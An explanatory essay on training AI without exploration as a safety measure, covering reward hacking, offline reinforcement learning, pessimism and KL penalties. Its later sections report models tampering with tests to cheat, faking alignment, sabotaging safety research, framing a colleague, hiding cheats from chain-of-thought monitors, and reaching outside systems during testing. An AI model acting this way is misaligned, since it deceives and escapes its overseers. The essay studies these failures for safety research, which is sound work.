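# Training AI Without Exploration as a Safety Measure

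## What does it mean to train without exploration?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system by reward. The system acts and receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. To find out which actions score well, the system has to try some actions whose results are not yet known, which researchers call exploration. Exploration can allow a program to learn to play a game better than its programmers, but it can also cause accidents, such as a half-trained robot driving into a wall.

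A system trained without exploration learns only from what humans have already done, or from records of past behaviour, and makes no attempts of its own until training is over. The advantage of this as a safety measure is that a developer can enforce it. It is harder to say how much safety it provides, partly because people use "exploring" to mean several different things and the ban covers only one of them.

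### A trainee doctor and an insulin dose

A trainee doctor learning to set insulin doses for people with diabetes reads a patient's chart and picks a dose. The rule for choosing a dose from the chart is the trainee's policy. In a machine, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability.

The reward is the score for what the hospital wants, which is healthy patients. Long-term health is slow and difficult to measure, so a hospital that grades its trainees every month will use something it can count, such as money spent on insulin. That spending is a proxy reward, which only approximates the real aim. A trainee who gives too little insulin spends less and gets better grades while the patients get sicker. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way its designers did not intend.

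In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested this case in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, using a proxy that prioritized cutting the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy without restraint reached a median true reward of about −599,000. The ordinary dosing policy they used as a baseline scored about −73,000.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy score can never lower the true one. They proved that, across all possible policies that choose actions by probability, this can hold only if one of the two reward functions is constant, and a constant reward can't guide behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy visits.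 They define hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. On this definition, a proxy is good for a certain range of behaviour but may be worthless beyond it, which is an argument for staying within that range.

Now suppose the trainee learns from a senior physician's case records. The physician is the demonstrator, and the patients and doses in the records make up the data support. A dose ten times larger than any the physician gave falls outside it, and a patient with a rare combination of illnesses may too. If the patients in the trainee's clinic differ from those in the records, the trainee faces distribution shift.

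### Three things people call exploring

Exploration in the strict sense means trials during training. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe it as taking actions that don't look ideal given current information but help the system learn about its environment. For example, a trainee might give an unusual dose to see what happens. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term more broadly, treating every interaction as exploratory and potentially catastrophic when the learner is unsure how the world responds, even if the learner picks the action that looks best.

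A developer can prevent exploration during training by using offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this as training on a fixed set of records, with no interaction with the environment until training has finished. The paper also notes that if the records contain no examples of a high-reward course of action, the algorithm may have no way to discover it.

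After training, an imitator can still end up in situations its data doesn't cover. A small mistake can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, and with no example to follow there, it is likely to make another. According to Levine and colleagues, if the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations like those in the data, and a task lasts $H$ steps, the best general guarantee on the number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of one in a hundred and a hundred steps, that is a hundred mistakes, or one at every step. The guarantee improves to $H\epsilon$, or one mistake in the same example, if the developer runs the learned policy, collects the situations it reaches, and has an expert label the right action in each. These are worst cases, and many imitators do far better. But the remedy requires letting an unfinished policy act, which a ban on exploration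 rules out.

Offline reinforcement learning can also stray from the recorded behaviour because it tries to improve on it. To do that, it has to estimate the results of actions nobody took, and picking the actions with the highest estimates favours those whose value it has overestimated. The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of an action more when there is less data on it.

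A system can also run experiments once it is in use, even if its developer allowed none in training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely by imitation of an expert. The expert first intervened on each of five linked variables to see how they affected one another, then used what it learned to maximize one of them. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training data but strongly influenced it in the test. The agent ran its own interventions, found the link and came close to the best achievable reward. The expert's demonstrations were full of experiments, so the result does not show that every system trained by imitation will start experimenting. But human writing is also full of experiments, and a language model trained only to predict the next word could pick up the same strategy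 from a few worked examples with explanations in its prompt.

Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025) deliberately built such behaviour into robot policies in *Behavioral Exploration*. They trained the policies offline on expert demonstrations, together with a measure of how much the expert's next actions would explore beyond what came before. When an operator sets that measure high in use, the policy turns to expert behaviours it has not yet tried. In their example, a robot asked for a cup should pick up one cup after another until it has the right one, rather than wave its arm about or fetch a plate. The robot stays close to what experts do, but it still takes actions without knowing how they will turn out, in front of the person who asked.

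Hard selection doesn't require trials or unfamiliar situations. Suppose the physician doubles the standard dose in 1% of cases, and the proxy scores the double dose highest. If we draw 512 doses at random from the physician's habits and keep the one with the best score, it will be a double dose 99.4% of the time, even though every dose we drew is one the physician does give.

Language-model developers use this procedure and call it best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers, a reward model (a network trained to score answers) ranks them, and the user sees the highest-ranked one. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured how accuracy changes as N grows, using a small Llama model that they left unchanged. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.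 A better reward model would presumably delay the decline, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the general mechanism to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the prize. The paper proves that under best-of-N, the true reward has at most one turning point as N increases. The reward may rise throughout or fall throughout, but if it rises and then falls, it does not recover. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution's actions, is designed to weaken this kind of selection.

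Hard selection and leaving the data overlap. An answer that a model gives once in five hundred attempts is within that model's range, yet the reward model's training data may contain almost nothing like it. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to such answers. The remedies still differ, because adding records helps a policy that lacks examples but doesn't correct a wrong reward. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish offline reinforcement learning from their own problem for this reason, and leave open whether offline methods could prevent reward hacking.

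### Measuring the distance from the data

Several training methods allow trials but charge the policy for departing from a base model, a model trained only to predict data. The charge is usually the KL divergence, which for a policy $\pi$ and a base distribution $\pi_0$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The physician's habits can serve as the base policy, which gives the standard dose 99% of the time and a double dose 1% of the time. A new policy that doubles the dose 2% of the time has a divergence of 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.01), or about 0.004. One that doubles it half the time has a divergence of 1.61, and one that always doubles it, 4.61. A policy that never doubles it has a divergence of only 0.01, because dropping a rare action raises the divergence far less than making it common does. If the physician never doubled the dose,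 any policy that sometimes did would have an infinite divergence.

The penalised objective is the expected proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises it multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the action's proxy reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the double dose has a proxy reward of 1 and the standard dose 0, the new policy doubles the dose 2.7% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 60% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty therefore discourages rare actions but rules out only those the base never takes, and a large enough reward relative to $\beta$ can make the others common.

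### Training methods, from least to most exploration

| Method | What the training does | New trials in training | What ties the policy to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation | None | It copies the whole record, mistakes included |
| Imitation of only the best demonstrations | Copies the high-scoring part of the record | None, if others produced the record | It copies a narrower record |
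| Offline reinforcement learning | Seeks the most reward that a fixed record can support | None | Pessimism, or a limit on departures from the recorded behaviour |
| On-policy reinforcement learning with a penalty | Learns from the reward earned by the model's own latest attempts, minus a charge for leaving the base model | Many | The KL penalty |
| Unrestricted reinforcement learning | Learns from its own attempts with no such charge | Many | Only its starting point |

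A single method can fit more than one row of the table. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of learning the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded matches, combines the two kinds of imitation. Its agent first learns to imitate all the recorded players, then trains further on top-tier games alone. Training only on top-tier games from the start would give the agent too few examples, and it would cope worse with unfamiliar positions.

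Training a language model to imitate only the best attempts can reintroduce exploration. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this method as removing the failed attempts and training on the rest, weighted by reward. If humans wrote the attempts, the model does not explore during training. In several well-known versions, however, the model writes the attempts itself and trains on those that pass a filter for success. It is then learning from its own trials, even though it uses the same loss function as imitation.

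Developers also disagree about the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system for reasoning models, drops it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it for stability but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. After enough resets, a small measured divergence from the reference model no longer means that the model is close to human data. Even with a fixed reference model, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similar reward hacking at every penalty weight it tried when a weaker type of judge supplied the reward.

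### Three tests

"Safer" can refer to the training, to the finished system, or to what anyone can know about that system in advance. A method may do well in one of these senses and badly in another, so each needs its own test.

A system that explores can cause harm while it is being trained. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The concern is stronger in medicine, where Levine and colleagues consider it out of the question to let a partly trained policy treat patients. A system that tries no actions during training avoids this danger almost by definition.

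A system trained without exploration may still be unsafe in use. A robot that never made an exploratory move in training could carry habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up.

A developer who forbids trials can't check a new policy's safety by running it and counting the failures, and has to rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how the policy would do from records made under another. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain the simplest method, which weights each recorded case by how likely the new policy was to produce it relative to the old one. If the new policy is at most $C$ times as likely as the old one to take any given action, and a case involves $H$ decisions, the amount of data needed to guarantee an accurate estimate grows with $C^H$. For $C = 2$, this factor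 is 1,024 with ten decisions and more than a million with twenty. It stays small only when $C$ is close to 1, which means the new policy hardly differs from the one already in use. Other estimators avoid this growth, provided the records cover the situations and actions the new policy would reach.

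## What harm can exploration do?

The case for giving up exploration rests on the harm it can do during and after training. While a system is learning, it may cause irreparable damage. Afterwards, it may keep using a trick it discovered in training. In language models, trial and error may also make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model will do, which weakens one way of checking the model.

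### Irreparable acts

Suppose a learner must choose between two buttons it has never pressed. One gives high reward forever and the other gives low reward forever. Nothing indicates which is which, and the choice can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so both trying it and avoiding it are risky. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the learner finds out which button is which only after pressing one.

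Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that a learner can recover from every mistake. Some proofs assume that the learner returns to its starting point at regular intervals, and others that it can get from any situation to any other. A less obvious version of the assumption is to judge the learner only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. If a mistake leaves it in a situation where nothing it does makes any difference, all its later actions count as optimal, and the learner is judged a success. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

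In a game or a simulator, the assumption is true. A program that loses at chess starts another game. Language models often learn in a similar setting, on isolated computers that the developer can wipe after each attempt, but there the assumption holds only if the computers stay isolated. Axios reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had reached the systems of three outside organisations (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Anthropic's prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test was misconfigured and gave it access. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. These were tests rather than training runs, but a developer can misconfigure a training environment in the same way.

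Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out what happens without the assumption for agents that are asymptotically optimal. In any computable environment, meaning one whose behaviour a computer program could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best still available to it. This is a modest standard because it uses the lenient grading described above, so an agent that has ruined its prospects can meet it by doing the best it still can. Cohen and colleagues proved that, given one assumption about the true environment, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

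Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the "No Heaven" assumption is that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. An agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not permanently. If an agent could reach a state of permanent near-maximal reward and recognise it, it could stop exploring and stay safe.

The main step in the proof shows that the agent must follow every course of action infinitely often. Suppose it follows one ninety-nine times and then never again, though it keeps getting the opportunity. Now imagine a second world identical to the real one, except that the hundredth attempt brings maximal reward for ever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it can't tell the two worlds apart and behaves the same in both. In the second world it keeps passing up maximal reward, and by the No Heaven assumption it gets appreciably less in the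 meantime. It therefore isn't optimal there, even in the long run, which contradicts its guarantee because the guarantee covers that world too. The same argument works for any number in place of ninety-nine.

If an agent keeps getting opportunities to follow a course of action that destroys it with probability at least $\epsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With a 1% risk, that is 37% after a hundred attempts and 0.004% after a thousand. Since the attempts continue as long as the opportunities do, the agent survives only if the opportunities stop, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. In the real world, an agent with no means of destroying itself has also lost most of its other abilities. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means to destroy themselves, as staff at mental hospitals know.

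A trainee doctor with this guarantee would have to keep giving patients ten times the normal dose of insulin indefinitely, because no number of deaths would rule out the possibility that the next such dose cures everybody.

Real systems don't come with the guarantee. The agents known to have it are mathematical idealisations that consider every computable world. The theorem also puts no limit on how long disaster takes to arrive, whereas a training run ends after a finite number of steps. It can be sensible for a system to explore for a while and then stop, which gives up the guarantee and means the theorem no longer applies.

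In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent can choose a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 or an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The date may never come, and at the start the agent considers this as likely as not. Trying the uncertain action once is then worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes so much more confident that the date will never come that another attempt is worth at most 0.46. It then stops trying for good, although it may be missing out on the higher reward. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which he never found out.

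So the theorem allows cautious exploration. It rules out a guarantee that an agent will both eventually behave optimally in every world and stay safe in a world with traps.

An agent could avoid some trials by asking someone who knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never sees, and the product of these probabilities is its chance of getting through the whole task. The mentor's advice carries over to similar situations, with a loss that grows with the difference between them. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps as the task gets longer, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls towards zero in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly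 safe.

Their construction shows how many small risks can add up to a near-certain catastrophe. The possible situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky. A coin toss decides which is which, so advice about one section doesn't help in another. The risky action's chance of causing catastrophe averages 1 in 40,000 and is never more than 1 in 20,000. An agent that acts a million times and asks for help a thousand times learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

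This result is as much a problem for learning from a fixed record as it is for exploring. A system that studies a mentor's past decisions and then acts alone is like an agent that asked all its questions early and then stopped. But the result depends on a world where the right answers follow no simple pattern. Where the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that becomes safe while asking the mentor less and less often.

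### Unintended strategies

When the isolation holds, failed attempts do little damage. The danger comes from attempts that succeed for the wrong reason, because reinforcement learning strengthens them like any other success. But it can strengthen only what the model tries. Suppose a model would find a particular way of cheating once in 100,000 attempts. A training run of 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including the cheat, while a run of a million almost certainly includes it. After the cheat first succeeds, the model becomes more likely to repeat it and earn more reward.

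Developers run into this in ordinary work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes coding agents that were supposed to repair faulty software but looked up the published repair instead. In one case, the agent proposed in its reasoning to check for a more recent fix, then installed another release of the program and inspected its code. The developers closed the leaks they knew about, then had a separate "hack agent" search the training environments for more. They repeated the process until the hack agent found no working exploit. This is good evidence that no exploits remain that the hack agent could find, but weaker evidence that a stronger model would find none.

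In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a model brings to training from what trial and error adds. They gave models a game in which they combine numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that holds the test for checking its answer. If the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong, the model has cheated. Of eight models trained by reward alone, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the game.

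The researchers then took the models that had stayed honest and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and 1.2% of those were cheats. After this imitation training, the models still almost never cheated. Within a hundred steps of reinforcement learning, most of the larger ones had started cheating, and two finished with cheating rates above 96%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed honest throughout.

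Imitation made the model cheat, but rarely enough that a developer could easily miss it. The trials then made cheating its usual behaviour. A developer who had stopped after the imitation stage would have had a nearly honest model. How a model cheated also depended on how it had learned to cheat. One of the models that discovered cheating by itself changed the target to a number it could reach, whereas one that had seen o4-mini's cheats disabled the test, as o4-mini sometimes had.

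Cheating at arithmetic is mostly a nuisance, but a study Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that learning to cheat can lead a model to worse behaviour. The researchers, some of them from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, started with a pretrained model. They made sure it knew several ways to cheat at programming exercises, either through hints in the prompt or through further training on invented documents that described the tricks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming environments from Anthropic's own production training where those tricks worked, and tested it in situations unrelated to the exercises. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training in this way.

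The model learned to cheat pervasively. According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, it also pretended to share its developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with hackers. In one test, where the model worked as a customer-service agent, a hacking group secretly offered to free it from its constraints if it installed a back door. The model declined, but in its reasoning it weighed the lost opportunity against the risk of getting caught. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback improved its behaviour in conversation but left it misaligned in programming work.

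When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, the model kept cheating but showed far less misalignment elsewhere. Strict warnings against cheating made the misalignment worse. This suggests that much of the damage comes from rewarding the model for something it has learned to treat as wrong, and less from the cheating itself. Anthropic now tells Claude in training that such cheating is acceptable, as a precaution in case it misses some.

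*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models, because outsiders could not inspect Anthropic's model or its environments. With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. The four most misaligned of these runs had average scores between 4.0% and 6.4% across the evaluations. When invented documents replaced the hints, a run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model reached 12.8%, and two OpenAI models never learned to cheat.

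Most of the Olmo score came from one evaluation, in which the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its role will grow if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. A comparison model that had the same training with the cheats disabled also became somewhat more misaligned, so cheating may not account for the whole increase.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that only solutions that cheated passed. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Permitting cheating in the prompt kept misalignment close to the level of those honest runs, a benefit that Golechha and colleagues had not seen in their models. Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission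 in advance, by training the model on 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed the idea when asked, but came out of reinforcement learning more misaligned than before. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not read the documents.

The models in the honest runs also learned by trial and error, and they stayed about where they had started. So the harm seems to require both trials and an exploitable reward, and a developer can work on the reward. The experiments are weaker evidence about how models discover cheats than about what happens afterward, because in most of them the researchers told the model about the cheats. A model can also become misaligned without exploration, by imitating bad examples.

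The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. In an assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not warned of such severe misalignment. Anthropic is trying to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, but expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. A stronger model will try cheats that a weaker one would not have thought of, and the developer has to find them first.

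### Unreadable reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can have a second program read this text and flag any sign of intended misbehaviour. For example, models about to exploit a flaw in their reward have written "Let's hack". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this monitoring can work. First, nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer, which allows only a limited number of successive steps of computation before each word, so a longer chain of steps has to pass through the written text, which acts as working memory. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without doing so. The text is usually readable because the model first learned language from people.

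Korbak and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may make a model's reasoning less legible. Language models used to learn almost entirely from text that humans had written or judged, but reasoning models now learn largely from whether the final answer is right. This training doesn't penalize a model if its reasoning turns into private shorthand or its words take on new meanings, so long as the answers stay correct. In earlier experiments, language models trained with rewards of this kind drifted away from legible English, and Korbak and colleagues expect the risk to grow as developers put more computing power into such training.

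Yet the same training also helps make the reasoning informative. A reward that depends only on the answer puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good, so the reasoning can reveal an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. When a developer instead prompts an ordinary language model to think aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes. Giving up exploration might therefore keep the reasoning in plain English but make it less revealing.

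Developers can also make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring while fixing the reward. If they train the model to produce tidy or inoffensive reasoning, it may learn to leave out evidence a monitor needs. Korbak and colleagues describe a subtler risk, which arises when developers use a monitor to find exploits and then repair the environments that allowed them. Over many training runs, this could favour models whose cheating the monitor fails to detect.

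Golechha and colleagues have since compared their models' written reasoning with what the models then did. In some runs, the model reasoned towards an honest solution and then submitted a cheat it had never mentioned. A reader would notice the drift that Korbak and colleagues described because the text would stop making sense, but in these runs the text made sense and was still misleading.

In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, this happened more often when training included a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.02$ than when it included none. That weakens the case for keeping a model trustworthy by keeping it close to its starting point. One possible explanation is that the penalty applies to every word. Pages of honest-looking reasoning incur almost no penalty, because the original model would have written much the same, while a short cheat at the end earns enough reward to outweigh its penalty.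 The finding is tentative, and models differ. In other runs, the same 32-billion-parameter model cheated without mentioning it, while the smaller Olmo model and both OpenAI models usually wrote about their cheating.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies faulty rewards as a cause of unmonitorable reasoning, separate from pressure by monitors and from grading that accidentally takes the reasoning into account. If this holds for larger models, a reward that encourages cheating also makes the cheating harder to see, and correcting the reward could help with both problems without removing exploration.

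## How does offline reinforcement learning stay within its data?

In offline reinforcement learning, a learner still uses rewards, but it learns from a fixed record and cannot try actions itself. Researchers designed standard reinforcement learning methods for learners that can test their conclusions, and these methods go wrong in a predictable way when the learner has only a fixed record.

### Why ordinary value learning fails

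Most of these methods estimate a value for each action in each situation. The value is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. A single entry in the records consists of a situation $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ that followed and the next situation $s'$. For each entry, the method moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

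where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action is therefore worth the reward it brought plus the value of the best available next step.

The maximum covers every possible next action, including those that nobody took in that situation, and a neural network estimates values for these too. Suppose the insulin doses in a physician's records ranged from 4 to 12 units, and patients with high blood sugar did better on the larger doses. A network fitted to these records may extend the trend and give the highest value to 60 units, a dose that could kill the patient. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that value estimates can be arbitrarily poor for situations and actions far from the data.

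Random errors can inflate the learned values even if the network's estimates are not too high on average. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 0.5, and the errors in their estimates average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.81 on average. Training uses that highest estimate to update the value of the previous action, which then becomes too high as well, as does the value of the action before it. If every step adds a similar error, the overestimate after ten steps is about 3.

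A learner that could act would try the overrated action, get less than it expected and lower its estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) points out that overestimation may even help such a learner by encouraging useful exploration. An offline learner can't collect new data, so the error stays. Training for longer on the same records doesn't help, since none of them shows what the overrated action does.

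### Pessimism

Pessimistic algorithms counter this by penalizing actions that have little data. The average of $n$ trials typically differs from the true value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so many of these algorithms use a penalty of that form.

Suppose the records contain 10,000 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.60, and four trials of action B, with an average of 0.90. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of trials, A loses 0.01 and scores 0.59, while B loses 0.50 and scores 0.40. A pessimistic learner picks A. An optimistic learner adds the same amounts, which gives A 0.61 and B 1.40, and picks B. Optimism makes sense for a learner that can try B again and find out whether it is as good as it looks. Seven more trials of B with the same average would change the pessimistic learner's choice, but an offline learner cannot run them.

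In return, pessimism gives the learner a guarantee, provided that every true value lies within one penalty of the recorded average. A is then worth at least 0.59, whereas B could be worth as little as 0.40. The same reasoning applies to whole policies. The policy with the highest pessimistic score is worth at least that score. Any rival's pessimistic score is no higher, and it is at most two penalties below the rival's true value. So the learner can fall short of a rival by at most twice the rival's penalty. The records therefore need plenty of data on a good action, but they don't have to show what every bad action does.

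Theorists measure how well the records cover the best policy by comparing how often that policy would take an action in a given situation with how often that combination appears in the records. If a combination would occur half the time under the best policy but makes up 1% of the records, the ratio is 50. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) explains that guarantees based on this ratio require more data as the largest ratio grows. If the records lack a combination the best policy depends on, the ratio is infinite, and no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions. Steier recommends that developers estimate coverage first and hold back the policy if coverage is poor.

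In a task with many steps, the algorithm subtracts a penalty at each step. A well-documented action still gets a low value if it leads to situations the data doesn't cover. Pessimism therefore differs from a simple rule against unfamiliar actions, because it also discourages familiar actions that lead outside the data.

### Joining parts of different records

A pessimistic learner can still outperform its demonstrators. Suppose the data records one driver who goes from home to a bridge and then takes a wrong turn, and another who starts across town, reaches the same bridge and continues to the hospital. Value learning gives the bridge a high value because the second driver got from there to the hospital, then passes that value back to the road from home because the first driver took it to the bridge. The resulting policy drives from home to the hospital, which neither driver did, using only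 turns that one of them took in the same place.

Imitation can't do this reliably. A learner that copies both drivers takes the wrong turn at the bridge half the time, and one that copies only successful journeys has no example that starts from home.

This kind of joining assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action, not on how the system got there. According to Jiang and Xie, this assumption makes learning from records tractable, because many different histories pass through the same situations. It also creates risk. If a hospital's records omit a drug that a patient took an hour ago, two patients who differ can look identical. The learner could then join the first half of one treatment to the second half of another, producing a dangerous combination that no doctor gave, even though every step is in the data.

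*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) examines when offline learning beats plain imitation. Offline learning has no advantage if the records come from a perfect expert and nothing more is known about the task, because both methods fail in situations the expert never visited and the reward doesn't help there.

Offline learning has an advantage over imitation when only a few moments in the task are critical. A robot reaching for an object can approach it in many ways, and only the grasp has to be exact. An offline learner can use the reward to tell which approaches are good enough and settle on one, while an imitator tries to reproduce every detail of the expert's movements. This advantage disappears on a cliff path, where any wrong step is fatal. Offline learning can also do better when the system will start from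 different situations than the expert did.

Offline reinforcement learning has its largest advantage over imitation when the recorded behavior is imperfect. A noisy expert sometimes drifts off course and recovers, which shows the system how to correct errors that a perfect expert would never make. For tasks that a system either wins or loses, Kumar and colleagues proved that, given suitable coverage, the bound on offline learning's shortfall grows with the square root of the task's length. The corresponding bound for imitating an expert grows in proportion to the length, so making a task four times as long doubles the first bound and quadruples the second.

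They tested this on simulated robot tasks, using an algorithm called CQL that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. The longest task was to pick up an object, put it down elsewhere, open a drawer and grasp what was inside. An imitator trained on expert runs succeeded 14.5% of the time. CQL trained on the same runs succeeded 12.3% of the time, or 23.5% after the researchers tuned it without further trials. When trained on an equal number of noisy runs, it succeeded 85.7% of the time. Imitation did better on some other tasks, including a door-opening task with human demonstrations, where it succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for tuned CQL.

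However, a person or program has to make the mistakes that noisy records contain, and here a script made them in a simulator. When such records are scarce, Kumar and colleagues suggest first running a policy trained by imitation and recording what happens, but this means an earlier policy still does the trial and error.

### Learning from the wrong reward

Pessimism can also protect against errors in the reward. This is more surprising, because the methods described so far assume that the recorded rewards are correct. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with false ones. The false rewards were all zero in one version, random numbers between 0 and 1 in another, and the negative of the true rewards in a third, so that the learner got the most reward for doing the opposite of the task.

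The researchers trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. CQL and IQL are popular with practitioners, and the fifth, the decision transformer, predicts actions from a target reward instead of maximising reward. The tests covered 15 D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running, and 15 Meta-World tasks in which a robot arm performs actions such as opening doors and pressing buttons.

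In one D4RL task, a one-legged robot should hop forward as fast as it can without falling. The task's true reward includes a bonus for staying upright. The table gives ATAC's scores on this task, on a scale where an expert gets about 100.

| Source of the records | Average in the records | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
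| One policy of medium skill | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Many policies of varying skill | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

When trained on records from the medium policy, an agent rewarded for falling over and going backwards hopped forward better than one trained on the true reward. The agent with the false reward stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 457 in the records.

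Recording stops when the robot falls, so bad runs are shorter than good ones. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to anything the data don't cover, including whatever would follow the end of a short recording. If all rewards are zero, a policy scores zero if it stays within the data and less if it leaves, so the learner learns to keep the robot hopping.

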